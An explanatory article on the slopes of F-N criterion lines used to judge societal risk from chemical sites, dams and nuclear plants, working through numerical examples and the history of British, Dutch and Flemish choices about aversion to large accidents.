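# The slope of F-N criterion lines: aversion to large accidents and the consistency of the rule

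## What is an F-N criterion line, and what does its slope say?

An F-N criterion line is a limit that safety regulators use to judge whether a chemical plant, a dam or a railway carrying dangerous goods poses too great a risk of killing many people at once. It is drawn on a graph with the number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, on the vertical axis. The line falls from left to right because regulators want large accidents to be rarer than small ones, and its slope sets how much rarer. *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online textbook from Delft University of Technology, includes lines for Dutch industrial sites, for dams in the United States and Canada, and for chemical hazards in Hong Kong and Britain. These lines differ in height and slope.

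### Individual risk and societal risk

Individual risk is one person's chance of dying from a particular hazard in a year. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), a public guide from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives some typical values. The risk is about 1 in 100 a year for five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend, 1 in a million for a gas fire or explosion at home, and 1 in 10 million for lightning. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which explains how the regulator makes decisions, puts the upper limit at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk for the benefit of others.

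Societal risk concerns how many people die together, which individual risk figures cannot show. Suppose two towns each have 1,000 residents, and every resident has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed in an accident each year. In one town, unconnected accidents kill one person about every hundred years, while in the other, a single gas tank would kill everyone at once about every 100,000 years. Individual risk is the same in both towns, and so are the expected deaths (frequency times deaths), at 0.01 a year. Distinguishing the towns requires a measure that includes the number of deaths in each accident.

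TU Delft gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing someone through a technical fault. With 1,000 such cars on the road, that means one death in a century. With 10 million, it means 100 deaths a year, which may well cause public indignation although the risk to any one driver is the same. Totals therefore matter as well as individual chances. But those 100 people die one at a time, and an F-N curve shows only how often a single accident kills a given number of people or more.

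The difference affects planning advice. O'Donnell (2009), in *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment*, explained that HSE based its advice on building near hazardous sites on individual risk. The advice took account of the people who would occupy a new development, but not those already living around the site.

### Building an F-N curve

Suppose a chemical site has three possible accidents, or scenarios, each with one frequency and one number of deaths. The numbers here are invented.

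| Scenario | Deaths | Frequency per year | F: frequency of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic gas release | 200 | 0.00002 (1 in 50,000) | 0.00002 |
| Explosion | 20 | 0.0002 (1 in 5,000) | 0.00022 |
| Fire | 3 | 0.002 (1 in 500) | 0.00222 |

The last column is the running total of the frequencies, starting with the largest accident. Only the gas release kills 200 or more people, so F(200) is its frequency. The gas release and the explosion both kill 20 or more, so F(20) is the sum of their frequencies, and F(3) is the sum of all three.

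The plot of F is a staircase. F stays at 0.00222 from one death to three, drops to 0.00022 from four deaths to 20, drops again to 0.00002 from 21 to 200, and is zero after that. F(50) is 0.00002, even though no scenario kills exactly 50 people, because the gas release is the only scenario that kills at least 50. People who confuse F with f, the frequency of an accident of one exact size, get this wrong.

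The expected deaths for the site are 3 × 0.002 + 20 × 0.0002 + 200 × 0.00002, or 0.014 a year. The area under the staircase is the same number. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* points out this equality in a similar example with two accidents. Readers cannot measure this area on the printed graph because both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. The stretch from 100 deaths to 200 is as wide on the page as the stretch from one to two. Analysts use logarithmic axes because the frequencies and death tolls span several powers of ten and would not otherwise fit on one readable graph.

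### The line and the test

The usual formula for a criterion line is

C(n) = k / n^a

where C(n) is the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill n or more people. The constant k is the base point, the limit at n = 1, and it fixes the height of the line. The exponent a fixes the steepness. Taking logarithms gives log C(n) = log k − a log n, which is a straight line with slope −a on logarithmic axes.

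Some lines also have cut-offs. A horizontal cut-off holds the limit at one frequency over a range of accident sizes, and a vertical one ends the line at a certain number of deaths. If the limit drops to zero there, no accident of that size or larger is tolerable, however rare.

Britain's regulator, HSE, never published a full criterion line in its main document. In 2001 it proposed that a single accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. This gives one point on the graph, and drawing a line through it requires choosing a slope. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, instructions (since withdrawn) for inspectors of major chemical sites, assumed a slope of −1. With a = 1, k = 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, so the line is C(n) = 0.01 / n.

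HSE described its criteria as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense. It thought this benchmark applied directly only to major industrial installations and might not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It also had to define what counts as one installation, and chose units such as all the chemical plant under one company's control at one location, or a whole cross-country pipeline. The definition matters because F adds up every scenario inside the unit, so a larger unit has a higher curve. O'Donnell, writing eight years later, called the benchmark an "indicative point" and said that Britain still had no widely agreed criteria for societal risk. About 50 of the country's 1,400 or so major chemical sites exceeded the benchmark.

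The benchmark remains part of British practice. HSE said in June 2025 that it was moving the framework from the 2001 document to web pages and did not intend to change its principles. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) builds on the same framework and also uses a single size of accident, one that could eventually kill 100 or more people.

A site fails the test if its curve F(n) rises above the criterion line C(n) at any n. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, express the test as one number, the intolerability measure v, which is the largest value of F(n) / C(n) over all n. A site is tolerable when v is at most 1. Only the outer corners of the F(n) staircase need checking, because between corners F is flat while the line keeps falling, so the ratio rises until the next corner.

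For the invented site and the line 0.01 / n, the corners give:

- at 3 deaths, 0.00222 / 0.00333 = 0.67
- at 20 deaths, 0.00022 / 0.0005 = 0.44
- at 200 deaths, 0.00002 / 0.00005 = 0.40

So v is 0.67 and the site passes. Every frequency could rise by half before the curve touched the line. The fire, the smallest of the three accidents, determines this result.

A regulator who used only the 50-death benchmark would have found the risk much less worrying, since F(50) is a tenth of the limit. Extending that point into a line adds judgements about accidents of other sizes, and those judgements depend on the choice of slope.

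Operators must still reduce a risk that is below the limit as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE calls a risk "tolerable" if society is willing to live with it for the sake of some benefit, in the confidence that someone is controlling it properly.

### What changes with the slope

The three lines in the next table start from the same base point, a limit of 1 in 100 a year at one death, but have different slopes.

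| Deaths (n or more) | Slope −1 | Slope −1.5 | Slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 100 million |

When the number of deaths rises tenfold, the allowed frequency falls by a factor of 10 at slope −1, about 32 at −1.5, and 100 at −2. The gap between the lines widens as deaths increase. If they start from the same limit at one death, the limit at 1,000 deaths is a thousand times stricter at slope −2 than at −1.

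The invented site passes at slope −1 but fails on both steeper lines, where v is 5.7 (slope −1.5) and 80 (slope −2). The gas release determines the result on both. To satisfy the line of slope −2, the operator would have to make that release about 80 times rarer, once in 4 million years instead of once in 50,000, and make the two smaller accidents rarer too.

The steeper of these three lines are stricter only because all three start together at one death. Suppose instead that they cross at the British benchmark of 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year. The line of slope −2 then has k = 0.5, and its limit for ten or more deaths is 1 in 200 a year, five times looser than the 1 in 1,000 at slope −1. For 1,000 or more deaths its limit is 1 in 2 million, twenty times stricter than at slope −1. Against this line of slope −2, the invented site has a v of 1.6 and fails by a modest margin, entirely because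 of the gas release.

Two national lines can therefore differ in both base point and slope. The Dutch line for industrial sites has k = 0.001 and a = 2, so its limit for 100 or more deaths is 1 in 10 million a year. The British line, with a slope of −1, gives 1 in 10,000. The Dutch limit is 1,000 times lower, with a factor of 10 due to its lower base point and a factor of 100 due to its steeper slope.

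Engineers usually call a line of slope −1 risk-neutral. The name comes from the case of a site with only one possible accident. Anywhere on the line 0.01 / n, frequency times deaths is 0.01 expected deaths a year, whether the accident kills one person every 100 years, 50 every 5,000 years or 1,000 every 100,000 years. On such a line an accident counts in proportion to the number of people it kills, as Høj, an engineering consultant, also explains in the slides *F-N Criterion lines*.

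With a steeper line, the expected deaths allowed per year fall as accidents get larger. With k = 0.01 and slope −2, the line allows 0.01 expected deaths a year from accidents that kill one person, but only 0.0001 from accidents that kill 100. A regulator who chooses that slope treats one accident with 100 deaths as worse than 100 accidents with one death each, an attitude that Høj and many others call risk aversion.

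The label "neutral" does not apply to sites with several possible accidents. The invented site has 0.014 expected deaths a year and passes the line of slope −1, reaching only two-thirds of the limit. A site whose only accident kills 14 people once in 1,000 years also has 0.014 expected deaths a year, but its v is 1.4, so it fails. So even at slope −1, the test does not rank whole sites by their expected deaths.

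The term "risk-averse" also causes some confusion, because in decision theory it describes someone who prefers a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average result. *Risk aversion in risk acceptance criteria*, a report from the University of California, Los Angeles, concludes that the attitude behind steep criterion lines is weaker than risk aversion in that sense. According to the report, any boundary steeper than −1 would express this attitude, even a curve whose slope varied, so a regulator who holds it need not draw a straight line. British writers on the subject, including O'Donnell, tend to use "scale aversion", which is a clearer term for counting a large accident as worse than the same number of deaths in small ones.

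Regulators and researchers disagree about the slope because they disagree about whether a death in a large accident should count for more than a death in a small one. The form of the rule is a separate dispute. Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that comparing a curve with a line can give unreasonable and inconsistent judgments. Changing the slope does not remove this problem.

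## How much weight does each slope give to a large accident?

The slope of a criterion line determines how much weight a large accident gets relative to a small one. For a site with a single possible accident, this weight follows exactly from the formula C(n) = k / n^a. The weight is harder to work out for sites with many possible accidents, where calling a slope of −1 "risk-neutral" is only partly right.

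### One accident: the slope as an exponent

Suppose a site has one scenario, with frequency f and N deaths. Its curve has a single corner, at N, so the intolerability measure is

v = f / C(N) = f × N^a / k

The site just passes when f × N^a = k, where −a is the slope. At slope −1 the regulator limits f × N, the expected deaths per year, and at slope −2 the regulator limits f × N².

The regulator in effect gives an accident with N deaths a disutility (a number for how bad an outcome is) of N^a. As Høj puts it, the slope of the line is the exponent in the disutility function. The next table shows how many one-death accidents count as much as a single accident with N deaths.

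| Deaths in the accident | Slope −1 | Slope −1.5 | Slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 1 million |

Dividing an accident's weight by N gives the weight of each death, N^(a−1). At slope −1 this weight is always 1. At slope −2, each death in an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as 1,000 people dying one at a time. Høj also works out slope −3, where each of those deaths would count as much as a million such single deaths, and warns that the weighting "can become quite extreme".

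These ratios don't depend on the constant k, so a regulator who moves the line up or down changes how much risk is tolerable overall but not the weight of a large accident relative to a small one.

The slope also affects which safety measures look worthwhile. Suppose the operator of a one-accident site can either halve the chance of the accident or halve the number of people it would kill by moving some houses. At slope −1, both measures halve v. At slope −2, halving the frequency still halves v, but halving the deaths divides it by four. A steeper line therefore favours moving people away from the hazard over making the accident less likely.

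Most sites have many scenarios. Bedford (2013) points out in *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction* that comparing safety measures then requires a way to rank whole F-N curves. Since the mid-1970s, a number of authors have used disutility to do this. The obvious way to extend the exponent to a whole site is to multiply each scenario's frequency by N^a and add the results, which gives the site's expected disutility.

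The F-N test depends only on the point of the curve where F(n) × n^a is largest, not on a sum over all accidents. Every accident that F(n) counts kills at least n people, so F(n) × n^a cannot exceed the expected disutility of the whole site (Markov's inequality). A site with an expected disutility of k or less therefore always passes. But a site can also pass with an expected disutility well above k, and how far above depends on how widely its accidents vary in size.

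### A curve that lies along the whole line

The extreme case is a site that can have accidents of every size, from one death up to a maximum Nmax, with F(n) equal to C(n) at every size. Its v is exactly 1, so it just passes. With k = 0.01, a slope of −1 and a maximum of 1,000 deaths, such a site would have an accident with exactly one death every 200 years, one with exactly two deaths every 600 years, and so on, up to one with 1,000 deaths every 100,000 years.

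The expected deaths, which equal the area under the curve, are the sum of F(n) over all n. On the line of slope −1 the sum is

k × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/Nmax)

This is the harmonic series, which grows slowly but without limit. The corresponding sum for slope −2, k × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), never exceeds about 1.64k. Each sum is the most expected deaths a site can have and still pass that line.

| Largest possible accident | Slope −1 | Slope −1.5 | Slope −2 |
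|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death | k | k | k |
| 10 deaths | 2.9k | 2.0k | 1.55k |
| 100 deaths | 5.2k | 2.4k | 1.63k |
| 1,000 deaths | 7.5k | 2.5k | 1.64k |
| 10,000 deaths | 9.8k | 2.6k | 1.64k |
| No maximum | no limit | 2.6k | 1.64k |

Høj uses such a curve to show a weakness of the test. With k = 0.01, sites with a single accident that just touch the line of slope −1 all have 0.01 expected deaths a year, while a site whose curve touches the line at every whole number of deaths has 0.075. Under the test, all these sites are equally acceptable despite the difference in expected deaths.

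The factor of 7.5 corresponds to a maximum of 1,000 deaths. It would be 2.9 for a site that could kill at most ten people, and 9.8 for one that could kill 10,000.

These sums also give a fairer comparison of the British and Dutch lines than the limits at any one accident size, such as 100 deaths, where they differ 1,000-fold. If the Dutch line runs all the way down to one death, it allows a site at most about 0.0016 expected deaths a year. The British line allows 0.075 for accidents of up to 1,000 deaths, about 45 times as many.

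In practice, some curves roughly follow the line. The number of people killed by a toxic gas release depends on the size of the hole, the weather and the wind direction, so a single tank can produce accidents of many sizes. In *QuickFN*, Fowler, Reston and colleagues (2004) looked for a quick way to estimate such curves for HSE. They modelled a typical chlorine site with 51 scenarios and a typical hydrogen fluoride site with 69.

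For accidents larger than a tenth of the maximum, they could reproduce the full curve with only five scenarios for the chlorine site and 12 for the hydrogen fluoride site. For smaller accidents, they drew a line of slope −1 leftwards from that point. The full curve lay somewhat above this line, but they judged the approximation reasonable. Both sites were idealised. The method saved much less work for a site with flammable materials, where the largest possible accidents are smaller.

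Suppose a site with this kind of curve could kill up to 1,000 people, and its curve ran exactly along the British line from one death to 100. The area under that stretch alone would be 5.2k expected deaths a year. A site with only one possible accident would fail the criterion with a fifth as many.

### What each slope holds constant

The next table uses tenfold bands of accidents to show where the expected deaths come from at two sites whose curves lie along lines of slope −1 and −2. It also gives the expected squared deaths in each band, which is frequency times deaths squared, summed over the accidents in the band. All figures are multiples of k.

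| Size of accident | Slope −1: expected deaths | Slope −1: expected squared deaths | Slope −2: expected deaths | Slope −2: expected squared deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 deaths | 1.93 | 7.1 | 1.45 | 3.3 |
| 10 to 99 deaths | 2.26 | 88 | 0.18 | 4.4 |
| 100 to 999 deaths | 2.30 | 898 | 0.018 | 4.6 |

At slope −1, expected deaths are nearly the same in every band, settling at about 2.3k (k times the natural logarithm of 10). The smallest band is slightly lower only because deaths come in whole numbers. So a site at the limit can expect about as many deaths from accidents that kill hundreds as from accidents that kill a few people each.

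At slope −2, expected squared deaths stay constant at about 4.6k per band. Expected deaths fall by a factor of about ten from each band to the next, and accidents with fewer than ten deaths account for 88% of them. In general, a line of slope −a keeps the expected value of N^a constant across the bands, where N is the number of deaths, and the exponent is the same as for a single accident.

For rare accidents, expected squared deaths almost equal the variance of the yearly death toll, which measures how widely the toll varies around its average. TU Delft's textbook compares a system that has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing one person with another that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100. Both have 0.01 expected deaths a year, but the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 0.1 for the first and about 1 for the second. (The textbook's table prints the variance,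 0.0099, for the first system instead of the standard deviation.) A regulator who picks slope −2 is therefore roughly limiting the variance of the death toll, while slope −1 limits its average.

### Where "risk-neutral" is right and where it misleads

A criterion line of slope −1 is correctly called "risk-neutral" in two respects. It weights each accident in proportion to its deaths, and a site at the limit can have the same number of expected deaths in every tenfold band of accident size.

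It is misleading for whole sites, because the test does not rank them by expected deaths. At slope −1, v gives only a range for a site's expected deaths. If the site's largest accident kills 1,000 people, the range is from v × k to 7.5 × v × k. The invented site from the previous section had a v of 0.67 and a largest accident of 200 deaths, so its expected deaths could have been between 0.007 and 0.039 a year, and the actual figure was 0.014.

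Economists define catastrophe aversion more strictly. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines it as a preference for a mean-preserving contraction of losses, a change that pulls the possible losses closer together without changing their average. Someone neutral toward catastrophe would not care about such a change.

The test at slope −1 does depend on how deaths are spread across accidents, but it can favour a site with a larger worst case. Take the line 0.01 / n and a site whose only accident kills ten people once in 1,000 years, so that v is 1. Suppose instead that the accident happens just as often but kills one person half the time and 19 people the other half. Expected deaths are unchanged and the worst case is nearly twice as bad, but v falls to 0.95. For a given number of expected deaths, v at slope −1 is always highest when a site's accidents are all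 the same size, so varying their sizes can never raise v.

A steeper line does not reliably reverse this. On the line 0.01 / n², an accident that kills ten people once in 10,000 years has a v of 1. If it killed either one person or 19, with equal chances, v would rise to 1.8, as a scale-averse regulator would want. But if it killed either nine or 11, v would fall to 0.81. A regulator who added up squared deaths would rate both changes as worse, the second by 1%. So the exponent describes the weight of one accident against another, but it does not guarantee that a wider spread of accidents within a site will raise v.

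### F-N charts and f-N charts

Some dam authorities use a different chart, on which the same line means something else. An f-N chart, with a small f, plots each scenario as a separate point at its own frequency and number of deaths, whereas an F-N chart adds up frequencies from the largest accident downwards. *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, an article in a hydropower industry journal, reports that F-N charts are the most widely used among jurisdictions that explicitly consider risk in dam safety decisions. It says the US Bureau of Reclamation, which owns 360 large dams and dikes in the American West, chose f-N charts instead, and gives two examples of how the choice affects the outcome.

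Checking each point separately is a much weaker test than checking the cumulative curve. A site could have a separate scenario for every number of deaths n from one to 1,000, each with a frequency of exactly k / n, and every scenario would pass because its point sits on the line. Each scenario would add k expected deaths a year, for a total of 1,000k. A cumulative curve that stayed within the same line up to 1,000 deaths would give at most about 7.5k. On an F-N chart this site would have a v of about 370.

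The Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019), a chapter in a manual it shares with the US Army Corps of Engineers, works through an example that allows a more realistic comparison. The dam in the example could breach in three ways, called potential failure modes. Each has several branches, 12 in all, with different frequencies and death tolls. The next table compares the branches with the line 0.001 / n, which corresponds to Reclamation's threshold of 0.001 for annualized life loss, the expected number of deaths a year.

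| What the analyst compares with the line | Worst result, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|
| Each of the 12 branches separately | 7.5 |
| Each failure mode as one point | 13.2 |
| The cumulative F-N curve | 12.7 (at 34 deaths) |
| Total expected deaths for the dam | 20.2 |

This dam is far above the line by any method. The third failure mode is closer to the limit, and whether it passes depends on whether the analyst plots its branches separately or together. Each of the five branches is below the line, at 0.15 to 0.54 of the permitted risk, but the failure mode plotted as a single point is at 1.85 times the limit.

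To plot a failure mode as one point, Reclamation adds up the frequencies of its branches and uses their average number of deaths, weighted by frequency. The dam's first failure mode therefore appears at 43 deaths, although each of its branches kills either 34 people or 225. At slope −1 the averaging doesn't affect the result, because frequency times average deaths still equals the total expected deaths. On a steeper line it would understate the risk. The squared-deaths score of this failure mode is 1.06 if the analyst adds the scores of the separate branches, but 0.57 if the analyst squares the average.

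The Bureau of Reclamation avoids the grouping problem by also plotting the total for the whole dam. Its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) compare that total with a limit in three parts. Up to ten deaths, the dam's total yearly chance of failure should be below 1 in 10,000. From ten to 1,000 deaths, the limit falls with a slope of −1, along a line of 0.001 expected deaths a year. Beyond 1,000 deaths, it is flat at 1 in a million.

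The sloping part is fully risk-neutral because it limits the sum of expected deaths over all failure modes, which an F-N line of the same slope does not do. The flat part gives each death less weight in a larger accident. A dam that could kill 10,000 people is allowed a failure probability of 1 in a million a year, which means 0.01 expected deaths a year, ten times what the sloping part allows. Reclamation reasons that further spending brings diminishing returns below such probabilities, although it expects staff to look harder for practicable improvements as the possible death toll rises. The limits are guidelines, and a written safety case can override them.

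In its guidelines, Reclamation also uses the term "risk-neutral" in a different sense, to describe a change to a dam or its operation that causes no appreciable increase in total risk.

In the 2019 manual, Reclamation says it uses only the f-N chart because decision makers find it easier to understand. The Corps adds an F-N chart because it shows the range of possible death tolls, which a point at the average leaves out.

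The same criterion has a different slope on each chart. On an F-N line of slope −1, the frequency of an accident with exactly n deaths is k / (n × (n + 1)), which falls at a slope of about −2. Someone who plotted the frequencies of exact death tolls and saw a slope of −2 might conclude that the regulator was scale-averse, even though the cumulative line has a slope of −1. The manual mentions that some organisations have tried to convert one kind of chart to the other, but Reclamation and the Corps have chosen not to.

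### Weight on the deaths or on the probability

So far the extra weight of a large accident has come from an exponent on the number of deaths. But the same line also fits a different explanation. Take a slope of −1.5 and a single accident with probability p and x deaths. All accidents on the line have the same value of

p × x^1.5

Raising this to the power two-thirds gives

p^0.67 × x

which is also the same for every accident on the line. In this version deaths count in simple proportion, and the exponent is on the probability. Because the exponent is less than one, reducing a probability reduces the score by less than the same proportion. An accident with ten times the deaths must be about 32 times rarer because each reduction in probability counts for less, and not because its deaths count for more.

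In *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, Momal (2014) proposes the version with the exponent on probability. He starts from a line that the British engineer F. R. Farmer drew in 1967 for releases from nuclear reactors. He writes the line's score as p^0.66 × x and generalises this to p^(1−b) × x, where b measures aversion and lies between zero and one. A line of slope −a corresponds to b = 1 − 1/a, so b is zero at slope −1, a third at −1.5 and a half at −2.

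Momal argues that this goes beyond expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. In that theory, someone with wealth w who might lose x with probability p values the risk at

p × [U(w) − U(w − x)]

where U is the utility of a given level of wealth. The part in brackets can grow as steeply as one likes with the size of the loss, so there is plenty of room for scale aversion. But p always enters in simple proportion, and halving the probability always halves the risk. Momal notes that the converse also holds: any score that is proportional to p can be written as an expected utility. An exponent on deaths is therefore compatible with the theory, and an exponent on probability is not.

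Momal acknowledges that the exponent on probability has strange consequences. The score equals the expected loss times a multiplier, p^(−b), that depends only on the accident's probability. With b at one third, the multiplier is 10 for an accident with a probability of 1 in 1,000, 100 at 1 in a million, and 1,000 at 1 in a billion. So by this score, the safer a plant becomes, the more its owner should spend per unit of remaining expected loss.

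In Momal's numerical example, an accident costing 100 billion has a probability of 1 in a million a year. The expected loss is 100,000 a year, but the score is 10 million. Making the accident ten times less likely divides the score by 4.67, to about 2.1 million, whereas expected utility theory would divide it by ten. Momal defends this by pointing out that the score always falls when the probability falls. A multiplier that fell along with the probability would require a negative b, which would put the score below the expected loss and so imply a preference for risk.

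Both versions rank single accidents in the same order, but they differ when the scores of several scenarios are added up. Suppose an analyst lists the rupture of a tank as one scenario with probability p and 200 deaths. A colleague lists it as two, rupture by day and rupture by night, each with probability p/2 and 200 deaths. With the exponent on deaths, the two halves add up to the original score. With the exponent on probability, each half scores 0.63 of the original, so the colleague's list makes the site look 26% riskier, although the tank is the same. Splitting the rupture into ten equal parts would more than double the score.

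Merging all scenarios with the same death toll before applying the exponent would not solve the problem. If the two halves had 199 and 201 deaths instead of 200 each, they could not be merged, and the extra 26% would come back. The choice of time period causes the same problem, because ten separate years of risk have a total score about twice that of a single ten-year period.

The F-N test avoids this. F adds up frequencies, so splitting a scenario into two with half the frequency each leaves F(n) unchanged at every n. Because the test uses only the worst point on the curve, it ranks sites the same way whether it compares F(n) × n^1.5 or F(n)^0.67 × n. A regulator's line of slope −1.5 therefore cannot show whether the regulator gives more weight to deaths in large accidents or overweights small probabilities.

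## Why did regulators choose different slopes?

A line of slope −1.5 fits two quite different attitudes to risk, so we have to read what a regulator wrote to find out which one it held. Engineers and officials argued at length about how high their lines should be, but often gave the slope only a sentence.

### Farmer's reactor line

F. R. Farmer drew an early steep line in 1967, when he proposed a new way of deciding where to build reactors. Regulators at the time judged a reactor by whether its safety systems could cope with a chosen set of accidents. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, writes that Farmer found this arbitrary and wanted to examine a whole range of accidents, each with a probability and a consequence.

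Farmer's graph plotted the probability of a radioactive release, expressed as years between such releases, against its size in curies of iodine-131. Momal reproduces two versions. The first is a general sketch with a line of slope −1, along which probability times release is constant. The second shows the limit Farmer proposed, which has a slope of about −1.5. On that line, a release 100 times larger must be 1,000 times rarer, so it contributes a tenth as much to the expected total release.

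According to the historian Wellock, Farmer bent the line because he believed the public was more averse to one large accident than to many small ones. Wellock is paraphrasing Farmer and mentions no survey supporting this belief. Griesmeyer and Okrent report in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, a 1981 review for the US Department of Energy, that Farmer also proposed an overall target of less than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor per year. A target for expected deaths does not favour any particular slope.

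The steeper slope did not last long in Britain. Griesmeyer and Okrent note that later papers, including Farmer's own 1976 paper with J. R. Beattie, expressed the line as a formula with a slope of −1.

Farmer's −1.5 also means something different from −1.5 on an F-N graph. His line limited releases, and the deaths that a release causes depend on how many people live nearby. It also applied to one accident sequence at a time. Some analysts had begun to add up the risk along the line to estimate the reactor's total risk. Okrent (1975) warned in *On Limit-Line Curves in Risk Evaluation* that this estimate could be too low, because a great many sequences might lie just beneath the line.

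Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) read Farmer's lines as probability densities, from which the overall risk is easy to calculate. If the density is a frequency per curie, adding up the frequencies of all releases above a given size turns a slope of −1.5 into −0.5, and the expected harm grows with the size of the accident. If it is a frequency per tenfold band of releases, as in the later British assessments, the cumulative slope stays at −1.5. A line that Farmer drew to guard against large accidents can therefore be lenient towards them, depending on how an analyst reads the vertical axis.

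### Other British proposals of the 1970s

Bowen, a contemporary of Farmer, proposed another way to deal with very large accidents. According to Griesmeyer and Okrent, he suggested in 1975 that anyone's risk of death from a single facility should be limited to 1 in 100,000 a year. He opposed a lower limit for possible disasters because he thought operators would struggle to show that they met it, or even to meet it. He also argued that if a disaster did happen, it would be hard to tell bad luck from a badly wrong risk analysis. Instead, he wanted plants capable of a disaster to show with about 99% confidence that they met the ordinary limit.

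G. H. Kinchin of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested in 1978 that the total risk of early deaths from nuclear reactors should be roughly comparable with the risk from meteorites. He assumed there would be 100 British reactors and allowed each a hundredth of that risk. For cancers that would kill people years later, he allowed a frequency 30 times higher.

Britain's Construction Industry Research and Information Association published criteria for the collapse of buildings and bridges in 1977. For each type of structure, the permitted chance of failure was inversely proportional to the number of people likely to be in or near it, which is a slope of −1. But the association also multiplied this limit by a "social criterion factor", which was 5 for towers, masts and offshore structures, 0.5 for bridges, 0.05 for homes and workplaces, and 0.005 for dams and places of assembly.

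Suppose a bridge would hold ten people when it failed and an assembly hall would hold 1,000. The hall has 100 times as many people, but the formula makes its limit 10,000 times lower. The slope between the two structures is therefore −2, although the formula for each has a slope of −1. The association was uneasy about this kind of aversion. It observed that society had spent disproportionate sums on preventing large failures, and hoped to make the spending more rational by capping it.

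### Canvey Island and the British slope of −1

The height of the British line was based on the danger at Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where a concentration of oil and gas installations stood close to homes. HSE assessed that danger twice, and in 1991 a government advisory committee on dangerous substances used the second assessment to set criteria for moving hazardous goods by road, rail and sea. The 1992 edition of HSE's guide to tolerable risk, which ONR now keeps online, describes how the committee set them.

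The committee treated the risk at Canvey as just tolerable and set the limit for a local community at one accident killing 500 people every 5,000 years. It then drew a line of slope −1 through that point, with the formula 0.1 / n, and made "no specific adjustment for aversion to high numbers of fatalities". A second line of the same slope, 1,000 times lower, marked the level at which risk became negligible.

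HSE defended the choice of Canvey because public inquiries, ministers and Parliament had all examined the risks there. Using the same line for a road or rail route meant that nobody living beside the route would face a greater societal risk than the people of Canvey. Both reasons concern the height of the line, and on its slope HSE recorded only that the committee had made no allowance for aversion to large accidents.

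HSE's 2001 benchmark uses the same frequency as the 1991 line, 1 in 5,000 a year, but for 50 deaths instead of 500, so its line is ten times lower. The 1991 line covered all the dangerous goods threatening one community, while the 2001 benchmark covers a single installation. Because "1 in 5,000" appears in both documents, a reader could easily miss the change.

HSE kept the slope at −1 when it tried to develop fuller criteria. In 2009 O'Donnell showed a trial scheme with three parallel lines and two anchor points, the 2001 benchmark and a point from the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards, which first reported in 1976. Consultants had advised HSE that scale aversion might have a place in the overall decision, but that the balance of opinion was against building it into the numbers.

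HSE's advice on new buildings near hazardous sites implied a steeper slope, although it used no F-N line. Its 1989 rules set an upper limit on individual risk of 10 in a million a year and a lower limit of 1 in a million. HSE also classed developments by size, with ten houses and 30 houses as reference points. If the upper limit applies to ten houses and the lower limit to 30, then three times as many people means a tenth of the risk, which is a slope of about −2.1.

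That figure is a rough guide at best, because the rules concerned one person's chance of receiving a dangerous dose of heat, blast or toxic gas, not the frequency of accidents with a given number of deaths. But they show that the same regulator could be neutral about accident size in one document and strongly averse to large accidents in another.

Some of HSE's single-number scores for ranking sites, known as risk integrals, also gave extra weight to larger accidents. O'Donnell mentions a practical drawback, "salami slicing", in which a developer could lower the total score by applying for houses in small batches. With an exponent of 2, a housing project that exposes 100 people scores 10,000, while ten projects that each expose ten people score 1,000 in total.

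### The Dutch and Flemish lines

The Dutch line for industrial sites, 0.001 / n², applies to accidents with ten or more deaths. It is an "orientation value", which authorities use as a reference point when they decide on a plan or a permit, but it has no legal force.

The Dutch government counts deaths differently when it decides how much to spend on dikes. Jongejan (2008) found in a Delft doctoral thesis, *How safe is safe enough?*, that the industrial criteria gave disproportionate weight to large numbers of deaths, whereas the cost-benefit analyses for flood defences valued deaths in proportion to their number. When 1,000 people would die, a death in a chemical accident therefore counts 1,000 times as much as a death in a flood.

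The two policies have slightly different purposes, since a criterion line marks a level of concern and a cost-benefit analysis is used to find the best level of spending. That could justify different formulas, but not obviously a thousandfold difference in how much a death matters. A government that believed its citizens cared especially about mass deaths would have at least as much reason to apply that belief to floods.

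Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, has a line of 0.01 / n², which is ten times higher than the Dutch one and ends at 1,000 deaths. Any accident with a higher death toll fails the criterion, however rare it is. In *Can the theory of risk evaluation and management be applied to land-use* (2025), Schaerlaekens, an official in the Flemish government, reports that critics find it illogical to combine a limit on probability with an absolute limit on consequences. A company gets no credit for making an accident above the cut-off less likely, only for reducing the death toll.

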